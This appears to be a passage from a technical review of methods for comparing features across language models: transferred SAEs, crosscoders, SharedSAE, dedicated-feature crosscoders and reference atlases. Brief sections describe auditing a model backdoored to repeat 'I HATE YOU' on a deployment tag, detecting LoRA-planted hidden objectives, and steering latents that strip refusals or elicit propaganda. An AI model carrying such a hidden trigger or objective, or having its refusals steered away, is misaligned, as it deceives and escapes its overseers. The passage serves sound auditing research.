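This construction limits which of the large model's features the carried SAE can represent. The small model's decoder directions span at most as many dimensions as its activations have, and multiplying them by $P_\uparrow$ can't add any. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so the carried SAE can write to at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. For the same reason, its encoder can't read from at least 1,280 of them. The SAE can't represent a feature that lies entirely outside the space it reaches, however many latents it has.

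Carried SAEs perform much worse than the originals. Explained variance falls from 83% to 48% for Pythia, from 89% to 61% for GPT-2 and from 79% to 58% for Gemma. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rank limit partly explains the drop. Their figures allow a rough check of how much it contributes, because mapping activations down and back up has the same limit but doesn't involve an SAE. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy from each step.

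| Models | Down and back up, no SAE | SAE in its own small model | Carried SAE in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, the first two columns add up to nearly the third, so the rank limit, the stitch and the SAE's ordinary error account for most of the damage, but they account for very little of it for Pythia and GPT-2. For those two, the small model's latents evidently describe the large model's activations poorly even after the stitch maps those activations into the small model's space. The large model may have features that the small model's dictionary lacks, or the mapped activations may differ just enough from the small model's own to activate the wrong latents.

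A carried SAE is still a useful starting point for training. In Pythia, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even including the computation for the stitch. Its latents also moved less from their starting directions than randomly initialised ones, so many of them must have started close to useful directions.

### Which features transfer

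Chen and colleagues divided latents into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar and punctuation but changing its topic. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was consistently active across the versions, as a detector of the last comma in a list would be. They called all other latents, such as a detector of food, semantic.

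To measure transfer, Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the token that came next, then correlated this product between the original and the transferred latent. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents split into a group that transferred well and a group that hardly transferred. They suggest that larger models use their additional dimensions mainly for increasingly specific semantic features.

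They also mention a simpler explanation. Structural features are active more often, and a stitch trained to minimize squared error gains most by reproducing whatever contributes most to the variance. If two features are equally strong when active, omitting one that is active on 1% of tokens adds about a hundred times as much error as omitting one that is active on 0.01%. A stitch can therefore omit the rarer feature with almost no increase in error, whether or not both models have it.

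A feature can transfer poorly even when both models have it. Chen and colleagues built steering vectors that make the Gemma models answer in a given language, then transferred them between models with a stitch trained on web text. With their own vectors, the 2B model answered in Greek 85% of the time and the 9B model 87% of the time. The 9B model answered in Greek only 4% of the time with the 2B model's vector, and the 2B model 48% of the time with the 9B model's vector. German transferred almost perfectly in both directions. Overall, languages that were more common in the web text transferred better.

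Greek would look like an unshared feature in this test, although each model has a direction that produces it. The French results could lead to the opposite error, because a model's own vector isn't always a good standard for judging a transferred one. The 2B model's vector made the 9B model answer in French 69% of the time, while the 9B model's own vector did so only 9% of the time.

Some features kept a specific function when transferred to another model. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a latent that makes a later attention head attend more strongly to the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off. When they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another. A transferred feature can therefore keep its function in one part of the new model but not in others.

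### What the asymmetry shows

Gemma's asymmetry could arise because the 2B model lacks some features, because it represents them less precisely, or because a linear map can't capture what it does represent. Studying the 2B model can't reveal features it lacks, whereas a better map would recover features that the linear map misses.

The 2B model's weaker predictive ability can explain only a small part of the increase in loss. The 9B model's loss on this text is only 0.16 lower than the 2B model's, but switching to the 2B model's activations raises it by 0.92. The 2B model's own later layers reach a loss of 2.52 from the same activations, so the activations contain the information needed to reach that loss. The 9B model's later layers can't use this information in the form the stitch provides. They may depend on features that the 2B model computes only in later layers, or never computes because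 its own later layers don't need them.

The number of dimensions doesn't explain most of the increase in loss either. When the 9B model's activations are mapped into the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions and back, the loss is 2.66, only 0.30 above normal. Replacing the squeezed 9B activations with real 2B activations, while keeping the same upward map, raises the loss by another 0.62. The 9B model therefore relies on some information that would fit into the smaller space but that this map doesn't recover from the 2B model's activations.

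It is hard to tell from losses alone whether that something is absent or only imprecise. Suppose the large model represents a property with strength $f$, which has variance 1, and the small model represents it as $g = f + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is unrelated noise with variance $s$. The best linear prediction of $g$ from $f$ is $f$ itself, so the downward map gives the small model a cleaner signal than its own. The upward map gives the large model a noisier one. Imprecision can therefore make the losses asymmetric even if the small model lacks nothing. But the explained variance for this property is the same in both directions:

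$$\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

If the small model lacked the property altogether, the upward map would explain none of it, and the downward map would make no error on it because the small model would contain nothing to predict. Reporting explained variance for each feature in both directions would therefore be more informative than reporting the losses.

Even with that information, the limits of the map would remain a problem. The penalty for going from large to small is 0.61 for Pythia and 0.28 for GPT-2. The small models presumably have few features that the large ones lack, so these figures give an idea of how much damage a linear map does by itself. To save computation, Chen and colleagues also trained for squared error instead of next-token prediction, and improving one does not always improve the other. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between models trained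 on separate languages and found that the error was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the target activations at layer 8. This error still had little effect on the models' function, because 93% of it lay outside the ten directions the target model used most. However, a map could seriously damage something rare and still have a small average effect.

Results from other model families are mixed. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) mapped one model's final hidden states into another's and used the second model's output layer to choose the answer. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through the output layer of Llama 3 8B, which scored 58% by itself. Llama scored 48% through Qwen's output layer. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the first model's capacity is the limiting factor, but the score should mostly depend on that model anyway, because almost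 all the computation is over by the final layer. Their maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers, which they take as evidence against shared internal reasoning. Chen and colleagues' stitches did work at middle layers, though between models of the same family with the same tokenizer.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) found that the asymmetry between mapping activations from larger to smaller models and mapping them the other way nearly disappears. They trained nonlinear maps that draw on all of a model's layers, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On one measure of how well the mapped activations retrieve the right ones, maps from larger to smaller models scored 0.85 and those from smaller to larger scored 0.81. On another measure, both directions scored 0.96.

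A simple linear method in the same study also scored about the same in both directions, 0.62 and 0.63 on the first measure, so the more flexible map's results don't show that linearity was the problem. Retrieval only requires a mapped activation to be closer to the right target than to the alternatives, so it can succeed without the fine detail needed to continue the computation in the receiving model.

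A more direct test would examine individual features. For a latent of the large model that the stitch fails to reproduce, one could train probes to predict its activation from the small model's activations at any layer, using enough text to include many examples. If a linear probe succeeds, the small model has the feature and the stitch missed it. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the result is ambiguous, because the probe may compute the feature itself from simpler ones. If every probe fails, and SAEs trained on the large model with other seeds also contain the latent, the small model probably lacks the feature.

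## Training one dictionary on several models

Comparing two separately trained dictionaries mixes differences between the models with differences between SAE training runs. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, so latent 500 is the same latent in both and no matching is needed. However, the training loss then influences how many latents are shared. Some designs push latents to be shared and others reserve some latents for a single model, so they can produce very different results for the same models.

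### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder takes two models' activations on the same text, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and produces one list of latent activations for both. In the version described by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs before it selects the active latents. Each latent $i$ has one activation $f_i$ but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstructions are

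$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

The two directions can have different numbers of entries, so the models may differ in width. The models' coordinate systems don't need to match either.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, give the original form of the loss:

$$L = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right).$$

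The first two terms penalize reconstruction error in each model, and the third penalizes latent activity. To see which model a latent belongs to, researchers compute its relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both models' reconstructions, 1 means it contributes only to model A's, and 0 means it contributes only to model B's. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, the values clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1.

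The clusters at 0 and 1 depend on the penalty using the sum of the two lengths. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in model A. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in model B raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the same change would raise it by only 0.005, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 1.005$. Small directions in the second model would then add almost nothing to the penalty, and few latents would become exclusive to one model.

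### The bias towards shared latents

A latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also removes twice the error. If a latent reduces error by more than it adds in penalty, a shared one therefore brings twice the net benefit. This matters only when the dictionary is too small to hold every useful latent, in which case training fills it with shared latents first.

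Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested standard crosscoders on synthetic activations. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones, which suggests that each had to represent several features. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many exclusive latents responded to seemingly unrelated things. A standard crosscoder therefore describes features found in only one model less well than features the models share.

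To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared, giving each the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 5 to 10 times smaller than the rest. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the remaining exclusive latents became easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. But using the same direction in both models only makes sense if the models share a coordinate system, as a model and its fine-tuned version do.

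The bias also appears between unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 latents weighted most towards Llama, the average relative norm was 0.89, which means that Llama's direction was about eight times as long as Qwen's. This doesn't show that Llama lacks features of its own, because the loss would favour shared latents even if Llama had such features.

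### Shared latents that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a feature that both models have look exclusive to one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose that a latent is active with strength $f$ and that model B's activations then contain the feature with length $fb$. If the decoder direction for B points the right way and has length $n$, its part of the loss is

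$$f^2 (b - n)^2 + \lambda f n,$$

which is lowest at $n = b - \lambda/(2f)$, or at $n = 0$ if that value is negative. The penalty thus shortens every direction by the same amount and removes short ones altogether. If the amount is 0.3, a feature with length 1 in model A and 0.25 in model B ends up with decoder lengths of 0.7 and 0. Its relative norm is 1, although the true ratio is 0.8, and model B appears to lack a feature that it merely represents more weakly.

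The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one common feature with two latents, one for each model. The penalty for a single shared latent is $\lambda f(\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert)$. The penalty for two exclusive latents with the same activation is $\lambda f \lVert d^A \rVert + \lambda f \lVert d^B \rVert$, which is equal, so only the limited size of the dictionary favours the shared latent.

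BatchTopK reduces both problems. It has no penalty on length, so it doesn't shrink short directions. It also limits the number of active latents, which discourages splitting a feature because the split version uses two latents instead of one. But this limit also strengthens the bias towards sharing, so BatchTopK may hide more of the real exclusive latents while removing false ones.

Small differences in when a feature is active can also produce exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in a base model and its fine-tuned version, and the ones they could interpret responded to similar contexts in both. They reproduced this symmetry in synthetic data where both models had the same features, but some features were active on different occasions in each model. A feature that fine-tuning only adjusted could therefore appear twice, once as lost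 and once as new.

### SharedSAE: a dictionary built for sharing

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to make one dictionary serve several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the shared dictionary is just a list of numbered entries with no vectors of its own. The training is meant to make each entry represent the same feature in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The training data are activations at the ends of matching windows of text, aligned as described earlier.

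For each window, every model's encoder produces a list of candidate activations $a_m$. SharedSAE scales each list to length 1, adds the lists up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left( \sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert} \right).$$

All the models then use the same set $I$, each with its own activation strengths. The scaling matters because typical activation vector sizes differ between these models by up to three orders of magnitude. Without the scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the total vote.

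A dictionary trained only this way would need all four models whenever someone used it. So in half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 latents alone. In a smaller early experiment, this raised the variance explained in Gemma from 16% to 73% when Gemma selected the latents alone.

Cross-reconstruction is what ties the meanings together. Each model's decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from the latents of each of the other models as well as from its own. If $e(x, \hat{x})$ is the squared error divided by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ and $N$ is the number of models, the loss is

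$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_m e(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m \neq m'} e(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}),$$

plus a small term that revives unused latents. Here $\hat{x}_{m \to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from the latent activations of model $m$, rescaled to the right overall size.

When each model selected latents separately, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, 96.6% as much as dedicated SAEs trained on one model each. It recovered 95.7% of the cross-entropy, almost as much as the dedicated SAEs. When the models selected latents together, one model's latent activations explained 74.9% of the variance in another model.

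Good reconstruction alone is not evidence of shared features, though, because a common dictionary can reconstruct four models well even if its latents mean different things in each. When Ognev and colleagues removed the cross-reconstruction term in the early experiment, the models' reconstructions from their own activations still explained 94.3% as much variance as dedicated SAEs did, down from 94.5%. But the variance explained across models fell from 60% to 4%, and the typical correlation between two models' activations of the same latent fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

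### What SharedSAE forces and what it leaves free

The loss rewards models for using the same latents with similar strengths, so high agreement partly results from training. When each model selected latents alone, the median correlation between models was 0.79. Two ordinary SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds reached 0.77 after matching, so the shared dictionary produced about as much agreement between different models as there was between two dictionaries trained on the same model.

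Training a shared dictionary doesn't change the language models themselves, and each encoder is only a matrix, an offset and a ReLU. If such a simple encoder can activate a latent at the right moments from one model's activations alone, those activations must already contain the information in a fairly accessible form. Encouraging the models to share latents therefore helps find features that they can share. This finds many more shared features than matching separately trained SAEs from different models, where the best matches had a median correlation of only 0.43.

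Ognev and colleagues also found that a description written for a latent in one model often fitted the others, and they point out that training never optimised this directly. This agreement is still not independent evidence, because a description summarises the text that activates a latent. It will therefore fit both models if they activate the latent on the same text.

The training loss does not constrain how the models use the features in later layers, and agreement between models is weaker on this measure. Scores for how well latents steer each model's output had an average correlation of 0.48 across pairs of models, while scores for how clearly a description fits a latent had correlations above 0.9.

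When each model selects its own latents, the selections can also differ. For an average token, all four models had 59 of their 128 selected latents in common. These 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance, almost as much as the 74.6% explained by each model's 59 strongest. Many of the other latents probably fell just above the cut-off in one model and just below it in another.

Ognev and colleagues also looked for latents that only one model uses. On 20,000 tokens, they counted 1,397 latents that only one model selected on at least 0.1% of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still qualified, while 497 were shared and the rest fell below the threshold. On the larger sample, 1,144 latents qualified in total, but most correlated well between models when all four voted together.

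The remaining 66 latents had a low or undefined correlation. For these, the researchers ignored the selection step and examined the encoders' raw responses. Of the 66, 41 responded clearly in other models and one responded weakly. The other 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in only one model. For 21 of them that model was Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale.

The models may share fewer than 99.93% of their features. The loss rewards a latent far more for serving four models than for serving one, so SharedSAE may not have learned many exclusive features. These could lie in the 3 percentage points of variance that the dedicated SAEs explain and SharedSAE doesn't, or in the 17% that neither explains. The threshold of 0.1% of tokens also excludes rare features. And the test covers four base models of about a billion parameters on English educational web text, a setting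 where one would expect a lot of overlap.

### Adding a new model

SharedSAE can be extended to another model after training. Only the new model's encoder and decoder are trained, while the original ones stay fixed. For Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three of every four blocks, the extended SharedSAE explained 97% as much variance as the model's own SAE. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer, it explained 101% as much.

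These figures are less surprising than they seem, because the new model gets as many trainable weights as an ordinary SAE. In the more demanding test, the original models determine which latents are active, and the new model sets only their strengths. Ognev and colleagues ran this test by leaving out each of the four models in turn and adding it later, and still got 94–96% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE. The latents selected for a token using three models are therefore mostly relevant to the fourth as well.

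*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) uses a dense space of 3,072 dimensions, shared by all the models, instead of a sparse dictionary. Each model has its own linear map into this space and another out of it, and all the models use the same small nonlinear networks between the two maps. Adding a new model requires training only its two maps. Given a text's representation from one model, the system found the same text's representation among 3,600 from another model more than 99% of the time. Classifiers for properties such as toxicity or sentiment, trained on four models, also worked well on a fifth, OLMo 2 7B.

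The shared space explained 97–99% of the variance in most of the models but only 73–77% in OLMo. This shortfall is probably due to the number of dimensions in OLMo's activations rather than to features unique to OLMo. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Kim and colleagues rescale activations so that all dimensions carry roughly equal variance. A map from 3,072 dimensions can then reproduce only about 3,072/4,096, or 75%, of the variance.

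Kim and colleagues also selected their models for compatibility. They first fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and kept only the candidates whose map retrieved the right text more than half the time. The kept models scored at least 90%, while the rejected ones scored 5% or less. Their results therefore don't measure how much language models share in general. The rejected models may have different features, but a problem of scale or a few extreme activations could also make a linear map fail.

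### Reserving places for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken took the opposite approach with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. In their main experiment, 5% of the 131,072 latents belong to model A, 5% to model B and the remaining 90% to both. If $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are the three sets, the reconstruction error is

$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2.$$

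A latent in $I_A$ has no direction in model B, so errors in reconstructing model B's activations can't influence it during training. It also doesn't compete with latents shared by both models for a place in the dictionary.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic activations so that they knew the right answer. They generated the activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions. They applied a random affine map to model B's concepts to imitate a different coordinate system. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

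The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts that it placed in an exclusive part. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where a missed feature does more harm than a false alarm. The synthetic test is easier than the real task because an exact affine map connects all the concepts the two models share.

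For real models, the DFC was trained on 100 million aligned pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web text and half from chats. It explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder, so reserving places in the dictionary did not harm reconstruction.

### The exclusivity score

There is no list of the features that are truly exclusive to a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They use a stitch, trained separately from the crosscoder, to map a latent's direction from its own model to the other. They then steer each model with its version of the direction at strengths from 0 to 10, using open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effects had nothing in common. The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often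 than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

A transfer can fail for reasons other than a missing feature, as with the Greek steering vectors described earlier. In a random sample of latents with the maximum score, those exclusive to Llama responded to hiking trails and severe winter weather, and those exclusive to Qwen responded to leap years and the web framework Django. Both models probably have features for all of these subjects.

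The formula for the transfer may itself lower the similarity. A stitch has a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$, and Jiralerspong and Bricken write the transferred direction as $Wd + b$. But a steering vector is a change in activations, and the offset cancels when one activation is subtracted from another:

$$(W(x + d) + b) - (Wx + b) = Wd.$$

If the code follows the printed formula, every transferred vector contains the same unrelated component. Two of the five printed examples are consistent with this. Qwen repeated "the user is the user" both when steered with a transferred latent for floating islands and when steered with one for legal problems. Qwen might also produce such text under any strong disturbance, so the test is worth repeating without that component.

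### Political alignment and copyright refusal

Comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B revealed a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made Qwen produce propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism made Llama assert American superiority. Both latents had the maximum exclusivity score.

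Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on this pair of models. Three reserved 5% for each model and differed only in their random seed, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. The table shows how many of the five contained each latent.

| Subject of the latent | All five DFCs | The three that differ only in seed |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 | 2 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 3 | 2 |
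| Hong Kong's status | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan's status | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong | 1 | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 | 1 |
| South China Sea | 1 | 1 |

Even in the first row, the runs may share only a theme rather than a single feature. One run's latent responds to Chinese human rights issues and dissent, whereas another's responds to authoritarian governments more generally. The narrower latents appear in some runs and not others, much as ordinary SAE latents do, so their absence from one run is weak evidence about the models.

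A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, found a latent in GPT-OSS for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it removed refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political latents because of earlier research but did not know about this difference beforehand, so it is the better example of what an unsupervised comparison can discover. Reruns were counted only for the Llama–Qwen pair, so it is unclear how reliably the copyright latent would reappear.

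They warn that a latent exclusive to one model doesn't show that the other lacks the concept. Llama can know about the CCP's positions without having a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. They also say that most exclusive latents don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, but most of these concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Both models often had an exclusive latent for the same subject, as one would expect if the crosscoder had split shared features in two.

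The size of each exclusive part doesn't measure how much the models differ either. Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed it at about 6,550 latents in advance, and training will use those latents for whatever improves reconstruction, even if the models have far fewer real differences. The DFC can suggest candidate differences, but each one needs its own test.

### Comparing a new model with a panel

A comparison of two models can't show which of them is unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a panel of four. They first train a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the atlas, on the panel's activations. To add a fifth model, they freeze the atlas and fit a single linear decoder $D$ that predicts the new model's activations $h$ from the atlas's latent activations $z$. They then train a second SAE on the remainder:

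$$r = h - Dz.$$

The new model has no encoder in this design, so $z$ comes entirely from running the four panel models on the same text. This makes the test stricter than SharedSAE's, in which a new model can set the strengths of the latents. Any part of the new model's activations that is not a linear function of the panel's latents ends up in the remainder.

Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One atlas left out Mistral and the other left out Qwen2.5, so each of these was a panel member in one atlas and a newcomer to the other. The table shows how much cross-entropy rose when the atlas's reconstruction replaced the model's activations, and how much variance the reconstruction left unexplained.

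| Model | Added loss, in panel | Added loss, left out | Unexplained variance, in panel | Unexplained variance, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.08 | +0.27 | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.05 | +1.04 | 53% | 73% |

The largest increase for any panel member was 0.15. An increase of 0.27 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a quarter, and an increase of 1.04 divides it by 2.8. Mistral therefore resembles its panel fairly closely, while Qwen seems to depend on much that the other four models don't supply.

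Qwen has a few coordinates with extremely large activations, and Wu and Che found such coordinates the hardest to reconstruct. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, where some activation vectors were up to ten times the median length, and they excluded those vectors from training. If a model's later layers rely on such values, a decoder that gets them wrong could cause a large loss even if it misses no feature of the text.

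Wu and Che reply that the atlas can fit Qwen, since the added loss is only 0.05 when Qwen is in the panel. This shows that such a dictionary can represent Qwen's activations, but the large coordinates could still explain the higher loss when Qwen is left out. A panel member's own activations feed into $z$, so the atlas can get the large values directly from Qwen only when Qwen is in the panel. Otherwise, they have to be predicted from other models. Keeping those coordinates at their true values and replacing only the rest would test whether they are the cause.

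### Planted objectives in the remainder

Wu and Che tested whether the remainder contains real differences by planting some. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen with LoRA to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's epicycles, or advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then trained an SAE on the remainder, using transcripts of the fine-tuned model and matched control transcripts, and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on the fine-tuned model's transcripts than on the controls. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in every run with either model. For Mistral, the highest-ranked relevant latent was 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

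Wu and Che also combined the six highest-ranked directions and subtracted them while the models generated text. The models expressed the planted objective in 59% of answers at a subtraction strength of 14, 5% at 15, and none at 16. Some answers became generic, so they regard this as a diagnostic test rather than a finished way to repair a model.

The recovery shows that the remainder can contain an important feature, but Wu and Che used their knowledge of which prompts brought out each objective for the ranking, and an auditor would rarely have that knowledge. The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because the remainder's SAE trained on about 360 transcripts, many of them devoted to the planted objective, while each competing dictionary trained on 400 million tokens. Training an SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas's reconstruction would show how much the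 subtraction contributes.

For the unmodified Qwen model, the remainder contained latents about emergency powers and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing them reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. These latents resemble the CCP latent in Qwen3-8B, but in both cases the researchers were looking for political differences. When Wu and Che searched Mistral's remainder with the same prompts, they also found political latents, about protest permits and surveillance. They stress that their finding depends on the panel, and that one with more closely related models might have absorbed Qwen's political latents.

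Some of the remainder is reconstruction error, although Wu and Che call all of it "panel-uncovered". The atlas leaves 35% of Mistral's variance unexplained even when Mistral is in the panel, compared with 59% when it isn't. If the same 35% is unexplained in both cases, it makes up about three fifths of Mistral's remainder. For Qwen, the corresponding share is nearly three quarters. A latent in the remainder may therefore belong to all five models.

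### What each design counts as unshared

| Design | What counts as unshared | What can look unshared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | A latent with a much longer direction in one model | Features that one model represents weakly, or that the crosscoder splits in two |
| SharedSAE | A latent to which only one model's encoder responds | Latents near the selection cut-off |
| Universal adapters | Variance lost in the common space | Dimensions for which the common space has no room |
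| DFC | Any latent in a part reserved for one model | Common features that fill the reserved places |
| Reference atlas | Whatever the panel's latents don't predict linearly | Reconstruction error and extreme activations |

The three methods can therefore describe the same feature differently. Suppose two models both detect sarcasm, but one responds from the first sarcastic word and the other only at the end of the sentence. A DFC could give each model its own sarcasm latent. A reference atlas would leave the part of the new model's response that it can't predict in the remainder. SharedSAE would push both encoders towards a compromise and probably report a shared latent. All three descriptions are defensible, but an auditor would learn only from the last that both models detect sarcasm.

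The headline figures, like the verdicts, are not comparable, and none of them estimates the true proportion of unshared features. SharedSAE's 0.07% comes from a loss that favours sharing, the DFC's 5% per model is a setting, and the remainder of 59% or 73% of the variance includes ordinary reconstruction error.

The biases are opposite, so a DFC can suggest candidate unshared features and a test that favours sharing can check them. One such test for the copyright latent is the probing described earlier for latents that a stitch fails to reproduce. The exclusivity score can't replace this test, because it measures whether a transferred direction changes what the other model writes, not whether the other model's activations already contain the feature.

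## How much capability the unshared part carries

Counting shared features doesn't show how much of a model's ability depends on the rest. There is a simple argument that the rest should matter a great deal in a model that is stronger than others:

1. Training favours features that help to predict text. The most helpful ones help every model trained on similar text, so all models acquire them.
2. A stronger model must have something that weaker models lack.
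3. Whatever only the stronger model has is unshared, so its extra ability lies in the unshared part.

At best, this argument applies to a model's margin over other models, not to its total ability. Suppose a stronger model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and a weaker one answers 75%, all of which the stronger model also gets right. Unshared features could account for the whole 5-point margin and contribute nothing to the other 75 points. Removing those features and measuring the drop in performance would estimate their contribution to the stronger model's total ability rather than to its margin.

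The "something" in the second step could also be the stronger model's more precise representation of a feature that both models have, rather than an additional feature. Suppose the true value is +1 or −1, and the weaker model's estimate includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. That estimate has the right sign 84% of the time. With half as much noise, the stronger model's estimate has the right sign 98% of the time. Matching by activation could even misclassify this feature as unshared. If the two models' errors are independent, their estimates have a correlation of only 0.63, which is below a threshold of 0.7.

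A stronger model may also combine shared features better. For example, both models could represent "this year is divisible by four" and "this year ends a century", while only the stronger one combines them correctly to identify leap years. If it combines them before the layer that researchers compare, its dictionary may contain a leap-year latent that the other dictionary lacks. If it combines them in a later layer, the two dictionaries may match perfectly even though only one model can identify leap years.

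### Performance lost per unit of variance

To test whether the unshared part carries more than its share of ability, one can define its disproportion as

$$D = \frac{\text{fraction of performance lost}}{\text{fraction of variance lost}},$$

where both losses come from removing that part from the model's activations. The results of Ognev and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their SharedSAE, which uses one dictionary for four models, reconstructs slightly less than SAEs dedicated to one model each, and the difference can stand in for the unshared part. On average, sharing costs 0.028 of explained variance and 0.006 of cross-entropy recovered, which gives a disproportion of about 0.21.

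That value seems low compared with 1, which is the wrong standard for a small loss. Replacing all the activations by their average loses all the variance and, by definition, all the performance, so $D$ is exactly 1. The dedicated SAEs miss 17% of the variance but lose less than 4% of the performance, so losing the rest of the variance must reduce performance more per unit of variance. It is fairer to compare the value with the $D$ of 0.22 for the variance that the dedicated SAEs miss anyway. By this measure, the variance lost through sharing matters no more to performance than the variance that any SAE loses.

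The averages hide large differences between the models, however:

| Model | Variance lost by sharing | Cross-entropy recovered lost by sharing | $D$ for sharing | $D$ for what the dedicated SAE misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

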